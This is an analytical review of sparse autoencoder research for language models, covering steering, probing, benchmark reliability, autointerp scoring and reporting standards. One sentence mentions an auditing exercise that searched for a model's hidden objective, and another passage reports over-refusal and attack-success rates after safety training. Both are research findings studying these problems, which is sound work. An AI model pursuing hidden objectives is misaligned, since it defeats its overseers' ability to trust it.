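Part of this link may come from L0. When Wang and colleagues compared only SAEs with similar L0s, the average correlation fell to 0.17, and its confidence interval included zero. The correlation was 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 but slightly negative at the two highest L0s, though the negative values could be due to chance.

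Wang and colleagues also tried selecting latents by how much they changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering scores by 52.5% over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with autointerp fell to about zero. But in their outline of the method, they describe this second correlation as one between autointerp and the *gain* from selection. An SAE that already steered well would have less to gain, so the result doesn't prove that interpretability is irrelevant to steering. The result still suggests that users should test the particular latents they plan to steer with.

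### Comparisons with simple probes

A probe is a classifier that detects a concept from a language model's activations. An SAE can't give a probe extra information, because it computes its latents from those same activations. But if the latents match meaningful concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them might need less training data or be less affected by mislabeled examples.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE probes help a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on validation data. They compared the final test results when the practitioner could choose from five ordinary methods with the results when SAE probes were also available. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and ungrammatical sentences.

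With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and these choices would have slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also didn't help on average when examples were scarce or one class was rare. In a direct comparison on data with incorrect labels, they did no better than logistic regression, a standard simple classifier.

SAE probes also often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, where AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", didn't indicate that it would do worse in French.

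Among the SAEs they tested, a higher L0 made probes more accurate, while width made little difference. They also compared eight SAE types published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer types seemed slightly better for probing, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels suggest that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on practical tasks.

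Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results in 2025. SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples. This contributed to the team's move away from basic SAE research. In an online discussion with Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, team member Neel Nanda said the move also reflected other failed applications and known problems such as absorption.

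### Newer evidence from Qwen-Scope

*Qwen-Scope* reports more encouraging results from 2026. In one application, the Qwen team selected latents that fired more often on toxic text than on clean text, then classified a text as toxic if any of them fired. This simple rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 for English. With a tenth of the original 4,000 labelled examples per language, it kept about 99% of its performance. However, the team didn't train an ordinary probe on the same examples, so the result doesn't show that an SAE was the better tool.

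The team did compare methods for preventing code-switching, in which a model unexpectedly switches to another language. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models with a penalty on latents linked to the unwanted language. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced code-switching in all 12 tests, and by more than half in ten. The other two reductions, both for Chinese on the 8B model, were 31% and 26%. The method also outperformed both alternative training methods in 11 of the 12 tests.

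This is better evidence for SAEs, but a direction computed directly from the activations might work too. The Qwen team found the latents by comparing average activity on different languages, and the same comparison is possible without an SAE. A participant in the discussion with Marks reports that subtracting the average activations of two classes works very well for classification and steering.

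In another application, the team looked for safety-related latents that existing training data didn't activate, then generated examples that activated them. Trained on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 of these targeted ones, Qwen3-8B scored 77.75% on safety. It scored 72.00% when ordinary synthetic examples replaced the targeted ones, and 78.75% when trained on 120,000 real examples.

But the safety score averages performance on harmful and harmless requests, and the whole gain over ordinary synthetic data came from harmless ones. With the targeted data, the model refused 20.5% of harmless requests, down from 36%, but attacks succeeded 24% of the time, up from 20%.

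These applications show that SAEs can be useful, but they don't test whether SAEs with better explained variance would have worked better.

### Are probes the wrong comparison?

Unlike SAEs, probes need labelled examples, so someone has to know what to look for. Defenders of SAEs argue that they are mainly useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought of. Marks expects that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. On this view, the probing experiments mostly test whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts.

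A commenter in the same discussion suggests that the model's concept of harmful intent might differ slightly from the dataset's definition. An SAE that captured the model's concept perfectly would then do worse than a probe trained on the dataset's definition, although the SAE would be a better guide to how the model works. Nanda agrees that most of the promising uses involve discovery, but sees the large gap between SAEs and probes as a sign that the SAEs hadn't found the right concepts.

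Kantamneni and colleagues made two such discoveries. One latent that fired on ungrammatical sentences often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the label in 25% of cases. On those sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. In a dataset of human and AI writing, another latent led them to notice that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop.

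They later found that logistic regression could reveal both problems. An SAE therefore wasn't strictly necessary, though they might not have noticed either problem without one, since a problem is easier to find once you know it's there. Marks describes a similar result from an exercise in which researchers looked for a model's hidden objective and searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

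Marks is more interested in cases where people know which concept they want to remove but can't get labelled examples of it. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues used SAE latents to remove the influence of gender from a profession classifier without using gender labels. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still expects interpretability methods to help where there is no such shortcut.

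In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen team used the latents that questions activated to estimate how repetitive 17 benchmarks were, without starting from a chosen concept. These estimates had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with a measure based on how few questions were enough to rank 26 model checkpoints correctly. Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size may explain some of the agreement. Even so, GSM8K came out as more repetitive than the larger MMLU-Redux.

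### Which figures matter for which use?

Explained variance and delta loss matter most when the reconstruction has to stand in for the original activation, for example when researchers trace how a model reaches an answer. For other uses, a direct test is more informative, along with a comparison that doesn't need an SAE:

| Use | Most relevant figures | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing activations with reconstructions | Delta loss and explained variance on similar text | The original model |
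| Detecting a known concept | Accuracy on held-out and unfamiliar text | A linear probe |
| Steering | Success and fluency for the chosen latent | The difference between average activations |
| Removing or editing a concept | SCR, TPP or RAVEL | A supervised method or simple text edit |
| Looking for unknown concepts | Autointerp scores for individual latents, absorption and overlap between seeds | Clustering or searching the text |

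L0 affects most of these uses. RAVEL and TPP scores, for instance, tend to keep rising even above an L0 of 400. For an SAE that has to serve several purposes, Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150.

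## How reliable are the benchmark scores that a release could add?

Some benchmark scores are reliable enough to publish, provided the release also reports the settings used and how much the scores vary. In a 2026 audit of SAEBench, Chanin concluded that two of its metrics are unfit for judging SAEs and that most of the others can't distinguish between similar SAEs. Autointerp scores also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the SAE.

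The audit covers autointerp, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The newer version, sae-probes, was added to SAEBench later and uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Chanin left out absorption, which tests for one fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

### Scoring the same SAE five times

Most of these scores involve some chance. For autointerp, for example, the random seed determines which latents the evaluation tests. Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the seed, so any spread came from the evaluation itself:

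| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerp | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column is for someone who scores two SAEs once each. If the SAEs were equally good on a metric, their scores would differ by more than this only about 5% of the time. For a standard deviation s, the formula is:

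Minimum reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

The √2 accounts for noise in both scores. The 2.78 comes from the t-distribution, which is needed because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were known exactly, the value would be 1.96.

For TPP with 50 latents removed, the minimum reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. With only one run of each SAE, a second SAE would need to score about 0.177, nearly double, to be reliably judged better.

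These thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin says the noise varies by up to about twofold across four SAEs, but some differences in the detailed results are much larger. The standard deviation of the same TPP score was 0.025 on a narrower Gemma SAE and 0.003 on one for Llama 3.1 8B.

### A win that could be noise

Suppose a developer runs TPP once on each of two SAEs and gets 0.094 and 0.138, which are Chanin's averages for the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 and 16,000 latents. The difference of 0.044 is about half of what the developer would need to rule out chance, even though the second score is 47% higher. The same two SAEs average 0.800 and 0.806 on sae-probes, and that difference is also too small to rule out chance.

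More runs would help. With S runs of each SAE, the threshold becomes:

t × s × √(2/S)

The value of t depends on the number of runs, and the threshold is about 2.3 times s for three runs and 1.5 times s for five. Chanin's text gives 1.6 and 1.0 times s, which don't match the formula and would make too many differences look real. Five runs would lower the TPP threshold in this example to about 0.034, so a difference of 0.044 between five-run averages probably isn't chance. The developer would be wrong to draw that conclusion from one run of each.

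If two equally good SAEs go through 34 comparisons at this 5% level, one or two differences will look significant by chance. Even a difference that holds up over many runs shows only that the two SAEs score differently, not that the higher-scoring one is better.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Reconstruction, probing, autointerp and RAVEL's disentangle score improved. TPP fell for all four SAEs when the evaluation removed 50 or more latents. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at its standard setting of 10 latents. For one of them, the trend was a drop of about 0.09 over the period measured, roughly three times the minimum reliable difference in the table. A developer who used SCR to decide when to stop training could therefore stop far too early.

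A score that falls during training may still be correct, because the SAE might be spreading a concept over more latents, which would make the concept harder to remove by zeroing a fixed number of them. Determining whether SCR and TPP track quality requires SAEs whose true quality is known.

### Checking scores against known features

For this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench's artificial data and built versions of the probing, SCR and TPP tasks that use its known features. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and how closely the SAEs' decoder directions matched the true ones. The numbers in brackets are how many latents each evaluation used or removed:

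| Metric | Fewest latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

None of these TPP settings passed both tests. With 10 latents removed, TPP rose during training but did not correlate with the true directions. With 100 or 500 removed, it correlated somewhat with them but fell during training. At all three settings, TPP also correlated negatively with how accurately latents fired for their features.

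SCR looks better at its standard setting, where its correlation of 0.65 is close to that of sparse probing. But Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true features, and it scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features fired, SCR's correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each of these tests used only five trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed, SCR ranks better SAEs lower. A likely reason is that a good SAE concentrates the unwanted feature in very few latents, so most of the 500 are unrelated to it.

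I think this is enough to leave SCR and TPP off a model card. It also weakens an earlier argument for Matryoshka SAEs, since these are two of the five metrics on which Karvonen and colleagues found them best. The other three, absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, still support them. RAVEL's disentangle score is now the best supported of the SAEBench options for judging how well an SAE can edit a concept. However, neither RAVEL nor autointerp can be validated on the artificial data, because RAVEL needs a real language model and autointerp needs real text.

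Sparse probing has a weakness too, because a score near the maximum can't separate a mediocre SAE from a good one. With 16 latents, almost every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the SAEs' average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Developers usually compare small variations on one recipe. To imitate this, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many groups of latents had to reconstruct the activation at each training step. Each variant had three training seeds. Chanin then calculated how much of the variation in each of 34 scores came from the choice of variant rather than from the seed or fluctuations between checkpoints.

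Only seven scores had a share above 20%, which pure noise would exceed less than once in 1,000 times:

| Score | Share of variation due to the variant |
|---|---|
| Live latents | 78% |
| Cosine similarity | 40% |
| Explained variance | 39% |
| Mean squared error | 39% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% |
| sae-probes, five latents | 25% |
| RAVEL, disentangle score | 25% |

Chanin describes the first four as reconstruction metrics, although one of them, the share of live latents, doesn't measure reconstruction. Autointerp reached 16%. At their standard settings, SCR reached 9% and TPP 10%.

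The 20% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. RAVEL's disentangle score passed it, but its rankings of the four variants barely agreed between training seeds (average rank correlation 0.20). The KL divergence fell short, with a 12% share, but its rankings agreed much better (0.87). Its share may be low partly because the calculation counts steady improvement during training as fluctuation.

For nine of the 34 scores, each training seed produced a different winner, which would happen about 38% of the time if winners were picked at random. So a developer who trained each variant once and published the best score could easily be reporting the result of a lucky seed. Rerunning the evaluation on the same SAEs wouldn't reveal this, because the training seeds would be unchanged.

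The metrics also ranked the SAEs differently. The average correlation between their rankings was 0.44 across the four very different SAEs in the earlier test and 0.08 across the similar variants.

### Precise figures can still mislead

Explained variance was among the most consistent scores in both training experiments. In the comparison of four Matryoshka variants, it gave the same ranking for every training seed, with the variant that had the fewest groups first. Each extra group makes reconstruction harder, so one would expect this ranking whether or not the latents were any good. On the five-latent version of sae-probes, the variant with the second-fewest groups came first for all three training seeds.

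Both measures are precise: they give nearly the same result when repeated. That does not make them valid measures of how well the latents match real features. Chanin's summary rates the validity of the reconstruction metrics as "high" but gives no correlation to support this, and earlier tests on artificial data give reason to doubt it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found explained variance a poor guide to the quality of latents, and three of the SAE types that Korznikov and colleagues trained explained about 70% of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features.

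Other scores can be precise but miss serious damage. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a working SAE, so that each latent fired at the right times but added another latent's direction. Autointerp stayed at 0.790 and sae-probes at 0.881, because both depend only on when latents fire. RAVEL's disentangle score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Explained variance would also expose this fault, which is a good reason to report it alongside the other scores.

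An SAE with random weights and a similar L0 scored 0.694 on autointerp. A judge that always answered "no" would score 0.71, so a score of 0.7 is no evidence of interpretability.

### What moves an autointerp score

An autointerp score depends on the SAE, but also on the model that writes the descriptions (the explainer), the model that makes predictions from them (the judge), the prompts, the text and the example passages.

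The most detailed measurements of these effects come from van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. They varied the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the descriptions, and compared these effects with that of using a different type of SAE. Gemini Flash was the judge throughout.

They used four kinds of score:

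- **Detection:** The judge decides which passages activate the latent, much as in SAEBench.
- **Simulation:** The judge predicts how strongly the latent fires.
- **Fuzzing:** The judge decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit the description.
- **Purity:** The score measures whether the passages that activate the latent most strongly express the described concept.

These are the shares of variance for SAEs trained on Apertus-8B:

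| Score | Text collection | Draw of examples | Explainer | Wording | SAE type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 46% | 17% | 9% | 13% | 15% |
| Simulation | 39% | 47% | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Fuzzing | 29% | 8% | 6% | 57% | 0% |
| Purity | 23% | 62% | 9% | 5% | 1% |

On Pythia 160M, the SAE type accounted for at most 2%. Some of the effect of the text collection may be legitimate, since a latent for legal language could be easier to describe from contracts than from computer code. There is no similar justification for the effect of the draw of examples. One latent got the same description, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", in three draws, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01.

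Part of the draw effect looks like a fault in the procedure rather than ordinary sampling noise. The average simulation score over 239 Pythia latents was −0.12 in one draw and 0.52 in another. If each latent's examples varied independently, the error in an average over that many latents should be only about 0.02. The Apertus averages also rose and fell in the same order across the five draws. Something common to all the latents in a draw, perhaps a choice controlled by the random seed, must have shifted the scores.

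Average detection scores hardly changed between draws, which fits the small spread Chanin found for SAEBench's autointerp score. But the scores of individual latents were much less stable. On Apertus, the ten latents with the highest detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another no more than expected by chance. An average can therefore describe an SAE fairly under fixed settings, but the score on a single latent's page may mean little.

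Scores also depend on the judge model. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing scores stored on Neuronpedia for 500 GPT-2 latents. Scores averaged 0.864 with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge and 0.812 with Llama 3.1 70B.

Chen also found a shortcut in the test, because incorrectly marked passages had 3.6 marked tokens on average, compared with 1.9 for correctly marked ones. A rule given the number of marks in the incorrect passages, but not the description, scored 0.969, compared with the judges' average of 0.838. A similar rule without that information still scored higher than the judges on 500 new latents, by 0.902 to 0.844. Chen found no sign that the judges relied on the number of marks, so their rankings of latents may still be sound. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 isn't impressive when a rule can exceed it without the description. SAEBench doesn't have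 this problem because it gives its judge unmarked passages.

### Scoring latents without descriptions

A bad autointerp score can mean that the latent is hard to interpret or that the explainer described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by removing the description. A judge sees five short passages, four of which activate the latent, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

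Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves for 56 latents from SAEs trained on SmolLM2 135M, and were right 65% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy on each latent had a correlation of 0.84 with theirs. The correlation with the human results was only 0.50 for detection scores and 0.69 for fuzzing scores, but this comparison favours the intruder test because it is the only one in which the model and the humans did the same task.

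This method still needs a capable judge. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, it was right only 27% of the time, and its correlation with the human results was 0.64. A version that takes less compute, which uses a small embedding model to check whether activating passages resemble one another, had a correlation of 0.48.

Intruder detection doesn't depend on an explainer or the wording of descriptions, but it still depends on the text collection and the draw of examples, which had the largest effects on most of van der Ben and colleagues' scores. It may also have a shortcut like the one Chen found, because the intruder's marked tokens are chosen at random and scattered marks could sometimes give it away. I'd treat it as a useful second score for a release. Users who want to search for a concept will still need descriptions and a score for their accuracy.

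### What makes a published score readable

Two autointerp scores may measure different things. SAEBench tests 1,000 random latents by default. Wang and colleagues used its method but averaged 100 latents per SAE. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also averages 100, but selects them from latents that have already passed a filter. It also has GPT-4o grade them against a rubric instead of making predictions. A score of 0.8 from one of these methods can't be compared with 0.8 from another.

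A release therefore needs to report the number of latents and how its makers selected them. When Chanin tested 200 latents instead of 1,000 on one SAE, the average autointerp score fell from 0.820 to 0.790 and the standard deviation rose from 0.003 to 0.010. The release also needs to name the explainer, the judge and the text used. *DLM-Scope* (2026), which trains SAEs on diffusion language models, takes only a few sentences to name the judge (GPT-4o mini), the text collection, the number of tokens, the passage length, the maximum number of latents and the cutoff for dead ones. Van der Ben and colleagues' reporting checklist includes the explainer but not the judge.

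For other metrics, the benchmark's version and settings matter just as much. With five latents, the 65,000-latent Gemma SAE scored 0.852 on the original sparse probing test and 0.800 on sae-probes, so "probing accuracy with five latents" is ambiguous. On the narrower Gemma SAE, SCR fell from 0.287 to 0.208 when Chanin used fewer datasets. Chanin also had to patch SAEBench's RAVEL code because a software update had broken it.

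Finally, readers need the spread of the scores and the number of seeds, with evaluation seeds and training seeds listed separately. A complete entry could be this short: "SAEBench autointerp, version and default settings as linked; explainer and judge GPT-4o mini; 1,000 random latents; mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004 over five evaluation seeds; one training run."

Chanin's repeated runs on four SAEs took about 40 H100 GPU-hours and $30 in fees, or roughly 10 GPU-hours and $8 per SAE. That is practical for a single SAE, but the makers of a large suite could measure the spread in scores on a few representative SAEs and run the benchmark once on the rest.

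## What disclosure standards have been proposed?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a disclosure standard specifically for SAEs, although a lab or forum may have one that isn't widely known. Researchers have proposed individual checks, such as comparing seeds or using Korznikov and colleagues' frozen baselines. Broader standards cover AI models in general or interpretability research as a whole.

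### Model cards

The best-known general standard comes from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They proposed that developers publish a one- to two-page record with each trained model, because users were often discovering serious faults only after release. They suggest nine sections, which developers can adapt:

| Section | Reason for including it | Equivalent for an SAE |
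|---|---|---|
| Model details | Users can match known bugs to a version and see who made the model | Language model, hook point, type, width and version |
| Intended use | Users can avoid unsuitable tasks | Suitable uses and language model versions |
| Factors | Performance varies with groups of people, equipment and surroundings | Kind of text, language and position in the text |
| Metrics | Readers need to know why the developers chose a measure and how uncertain it is | Formulas and spread between runs |
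| Evaluation data | Others can check the results | Text, passage length and masked tokens |
| Training data | Readers can anticipate biases | Text, number of tokens and filters |
| Quantitative analyses | Averages can hide failures | Separate results for each kind of text |
| Ethical considerations | Readers can see the risks and what the developers did about them | Sensitive uses and removed latents |
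| Caveats and recommendations | Readers learn what still needs testing | Untested uses and training faults |

The model card sections on intended use, training data, evaluation data and caveats can be used almost unchanged in an SAE card. Mitchell and colleagues' sample card for a smile detector warns against using the detector to identify emotions, since the labels describe only how faces look. An SAE card could similarly warn against using the SAE on activations from a fine-tuned version of the language model, since the resulting reconstructions were useless in Tawfeek's tests.

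The model card sections on factors and results need more reinterpretation for SAEs. Just as a face detector may work less well with a different camera, an SAE may work less well if different software records the activations. The closest equivalent to groups of people is usually kinds of text. Mitchell and colleagues also ask for results on combinations of factors. An SAE might reconstruct English conversations and French articles well but French conversations badly, and separate averages for French and for conversations could partly hide this.

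Results by demographic group still matter if someone uses an SAE to make decisions about people or their writing. Mitchell and colleagues' other sample card shows that an early toxicity classifier performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A filter built from an SAE's toxicity latents could have the same fault, and neither explained variance nor L0 would reveal it.

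### Which sections do developers fill in?

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed the model cards on Hugging Face in October 2022. Only 32,111 of 74,970 repositories had one, but they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The table shows how many cards had each section:

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
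| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues found that only 26.9% of the evaluation sections in model cards contained results. This means about 4% of all cards had an evaluation section with results, though some developers may have put their scores elsewhere.

Software can make disclosure much more common. Model-building tools automatically wrote 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections. SAELens already calculates explained variance and L0 during training, so it could add them to a card with no extra work from the developer. The card for SebastianZw's *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*, a demonstration upload, contains only a hook name and loading code, and doesn't name the language model.

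Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately over the next three weeks compared with similar models. This gives developers some incentive to write a card, but it doesn't show that the cards helped people choose suitable models.

The 2026 study of automatically generated inventories suggests that documentation is still thin, although it measures completeness differently.

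### What can Hugging Face metadata record?

Hugging Face encourages model cards, but its guide *Building a model card* says they aren't required. A card can begin with metadata, a block of fields that software can read. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, these fields can specify the licence, training datasets, library, base model and any newer version. If SAE developers filled in the base model, users could search for every SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. The new-version field could direct users from an outdated upload to its replacement.

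The base-model field on Hugging Face doesn't quite suit SAEs, however. The site recognises four relationships to a base model, none of which describes an SAE: fine-tune, adapter, quantized version (one with less precise weights) and merge. If the developer doesn't specify the relationship, the site infers it, so it might list an SAE as a fine-tune. The documentation also describes no fields for hook point, width or L0, although developers can add their own tags.

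Hugging Face recognises SAELens as a library. VB, a member of Hugging Face's open-source team, described this change in *Update README.md*. In July 2024, an edit by reach-vb, also titled *Update README.md*, added the library to the first Gemma Scope card, whose only other metadata at the time was the licence.

Evaluation results can be recorded in two formats. The older one stores the dataset, the metric's name, its value and a source, so it could hold an explained variance. The newer one, described in Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, requires a benchmark, a task and a value, and allows notes on the setup. Anyone can also use it to propose a result for someone else's model, and a result can earn a "verified" badge if the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own service. This could make card scores more trustworthy, since they often come from the model's author, according to Hugging Face's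 *Evaluate on the Hub*.

But the newer format accepts only registered benchmarks on an approved list. A developer's explained variance measured on a private sample of text wouldn't qualify, and SAEBench scores would qualify only if Hugging Face approved a version of the benchmark.

### Conference checklists

Researchers who describe an SAE in a paper may also have to complete a conference checklist. NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, rejects papers that omit its checklist, but a "No" answer generally isn't grounds for rejection. These rules appear in *BaCP* (2026), a paper on shrinking neural networks.

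One checklist item covers whether a paper documents any new models or datasets it releases. The version reproduced in *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain* (2025) recommends structured templates covering training, licence and limitations. Another item covers whether a paper gives enough detail to reproduce its main results. Korznikov and colleagues answered "Yes" and cited their description of the model, layer, dataset, context length, learning rate, batch size and sparsity.

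These questions are useful, but answering them doesn't require reporting any particular quality figure. They also don't apply to the many SAEs that people release without a conference paper.

### A proposal for auditing interpretability research

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) calls for a system that continues to check claims after peer review. It gives the example of two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but their methods had made their results impossible to compare.

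One of the proposal's three parts is continuous review on a shared platform, where researchers could post replications, criticisms, negative results and partial results that don't fit in a paper. Another is a set of community guidelines, which researchers would debate and revise as evidence accumulated.

The third is source tracking, which would link each claim to the experiments, plots and assumptions it depends on. If one of these were wrong, the system would mark the claim as doubtful and alert anyone following it. This could have helped with the withdrawn claim about clusters and SAEs, which depended on Neuronpedia's formula for explained variance.

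Lan and colleagues also suggest some initial guidelines:

- **Null baselines:** Run the method on a random model, scrambled labels or shuffled weights, and check that the results get worse.
- **Negative cases:** Test random samples or the full data, and report failures as well as successes.
- **Causal tests:** Change or remove the component in question instead of relying only on correlations.

For sparse decomposition methods, which include SAEs, they add a more specific check. Anyone who claims that a latent represents a concept should measure its recall, then use causal interventions to test whether absorption explains the cases it misses. Chanin and colleagues did both for words starting with S. Lan and colleagues also recommend checking whether features reappear in several SAE training runs.

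The recall check needs labelled examples of each concept, so developers can't realistically run it on every latent in an SAE with 16,384 of them. They could test a sample, but researchers who make a claim about a particular latent would still need to test that one. Developers can more easily include comparisons with null baselines and other seeds in a release, because these comparisons can cover the whole SAE.

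Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an imaginary study of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The auditors reproduce the main plots but notice that the study measures only the probability of the answer "urgent". When they use a more suitable measure, the difference between the model's scores for "urgent" and "non urgent", several supposedly important components have little effect or a negative one, so the original result doesn't support the study's conclusion even though it was reproducible.

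The platform is still a proposal. Lan and colleagues haven't yet recruited users for it, and they present their guidelines as examples for debate rather than a finished standard.

### Assumptions and validity

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that a paper making a causal claim should have to say so in the abstract and name the method that supports it. The paper would also list the assumptions behind the claim, explain how to test them and discuss how its conclusions would change if they failed.

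For SAEs, Lin and Liu list four common assumptions:

- The latents match the language model's own features.
- Those features can't be split into simpler ones.
- Each latent represents one concept.
- The SAE captures every feature that affects the behaviour in question.

Evidence on feature mixing, feature splitting and different seeds gives reason to doubt all four. Steering doesn't remove these doubts, since a latent can change a model's output even if its direction mixes several features.

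None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu examined closely had a dedicated section on these assumptions. They report the same for a larger group of 30, but this is weak evidence about the main texts because that group's coders read only titles, abstracts and other basic information. The proposed rules apply only to causal claims, so someone who releases an SAE without making such a claim would be exempt.

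Mechanistic Validity, a website whose taxonomy was last updated on 16 May 2026, offers another framework. Its overview and SAE case study don't name an author or institution, so the framework has no established authority behind it. It divides the evidence for a claim into five types:

- Construct validity: whether the claimed feature is a coherent, testable idea.
- Internal validity: whether changing it has the expected effect.
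- External validity: whether the effect holds more widely.
- Measurement validity: whether the method gives reliable results.
- Interpretive validity: whether the evidence justifies the label.

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates SAE features "Weak" on all five criteria. The main reasons are that different methods may not find the same features, training runs often produce different features, and researchers rarely rule out other explanations for a label. For example, a latent labelled "deception" might instead respond to formal language that often appears in deceptive text.

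The case study also points out that it is circular to label a latent from the passages that activate it most and then treat those passages as independent evidence for the label. This criticism is fair for a feature page that shows only top examples, but less so for autointerp scores that test the description on new passages.

The case study's questions are useful for checking a claim, but its ratings are harder to rely on and aren't a substitute for evidence about a particular SAE. The case study contains no new measurements, and it describes the side effects of changing latents as almost never measured, although RAVEL and TPP were designed to measure them.

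### Did reporting rules work for microarrays?

Lan and colleagues cite a precedent from biology. Microarrays let researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in one experiment, but by the early 2000s, scientists were worried about how to interpret and compare the results. In 2001, the Microarray Gene Expression Data Society published MIAME, the Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment. It listed the information others would need to interpret the data and verify the results.

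Journals did much to enforce the rules. According to *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models*, the society persuaded *Nature*, *The Lancet* and *Cell* to require MIAME in 2002. Oliver (2003), in *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data*, announced that *Comparative and Functional Genomics* would also require it. The journal exempted studies that used a microarray only to select a few genes for further study, and it was less strict about depositing data.

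In 2004, the society asked journals to also require researchers to deposit microarray data in public databases. *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (Ball, Brazma and colleagues) argued for this requirement. *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009) reports that by 2009 most scientific journals had adopted MIAME and other fields had copied it.

It's less clear how much reporting improved. *NeuroTransDB* examined compliance scores for Alzheimer's experiments in ArrayExpress, a public database, in December 2014. The scores clustered around 4 out of 5, which suggests fairly good but incomplete reporting. However, they exclude researchers who never deposited their data.

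*Evaluation of Gene Expression Classification Studies* found that only eight of 48 studies had deposited both raw and processed data by February 2014, and another three had deposited only processed data. Most didn't give enough detail about steps such as normalisation for the analysis to include them.

Both results show that wide adoption of MIAME didn't lead to full compliance. Neither compares reporting before and after MIAME, so they can't measure how much the rules helped.

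Even full compliance might not have made results easy to compare. *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* notes that the guidelines call for methods but don't specify which results to present or in what form. Some of the original studies therefore lacked full lists of the affected genes with effect sizes and p-values. An SAE standard would have the same problem if it called for "evaluation results" without specifying the formula for explained variance.

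SAE developers also face less pressure to comply than microarray researchers did. Many SAEs are released without a journal or conference paper, so hosting sites and software libraries would be better placed to encourage it. For example, Hugging Face could show which important fields are missing, much as ArrayExpress scored its experiments.

### Objections to checklists

A complete checklist can make weak evidence look reliable. An SAE card could have every section filled in even if its explained variance was measured on only seven short texts. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it, and they also recommend outside audits. Lan and colleagues say that passing an audit should raise confidence in a study but does not prove it correct.

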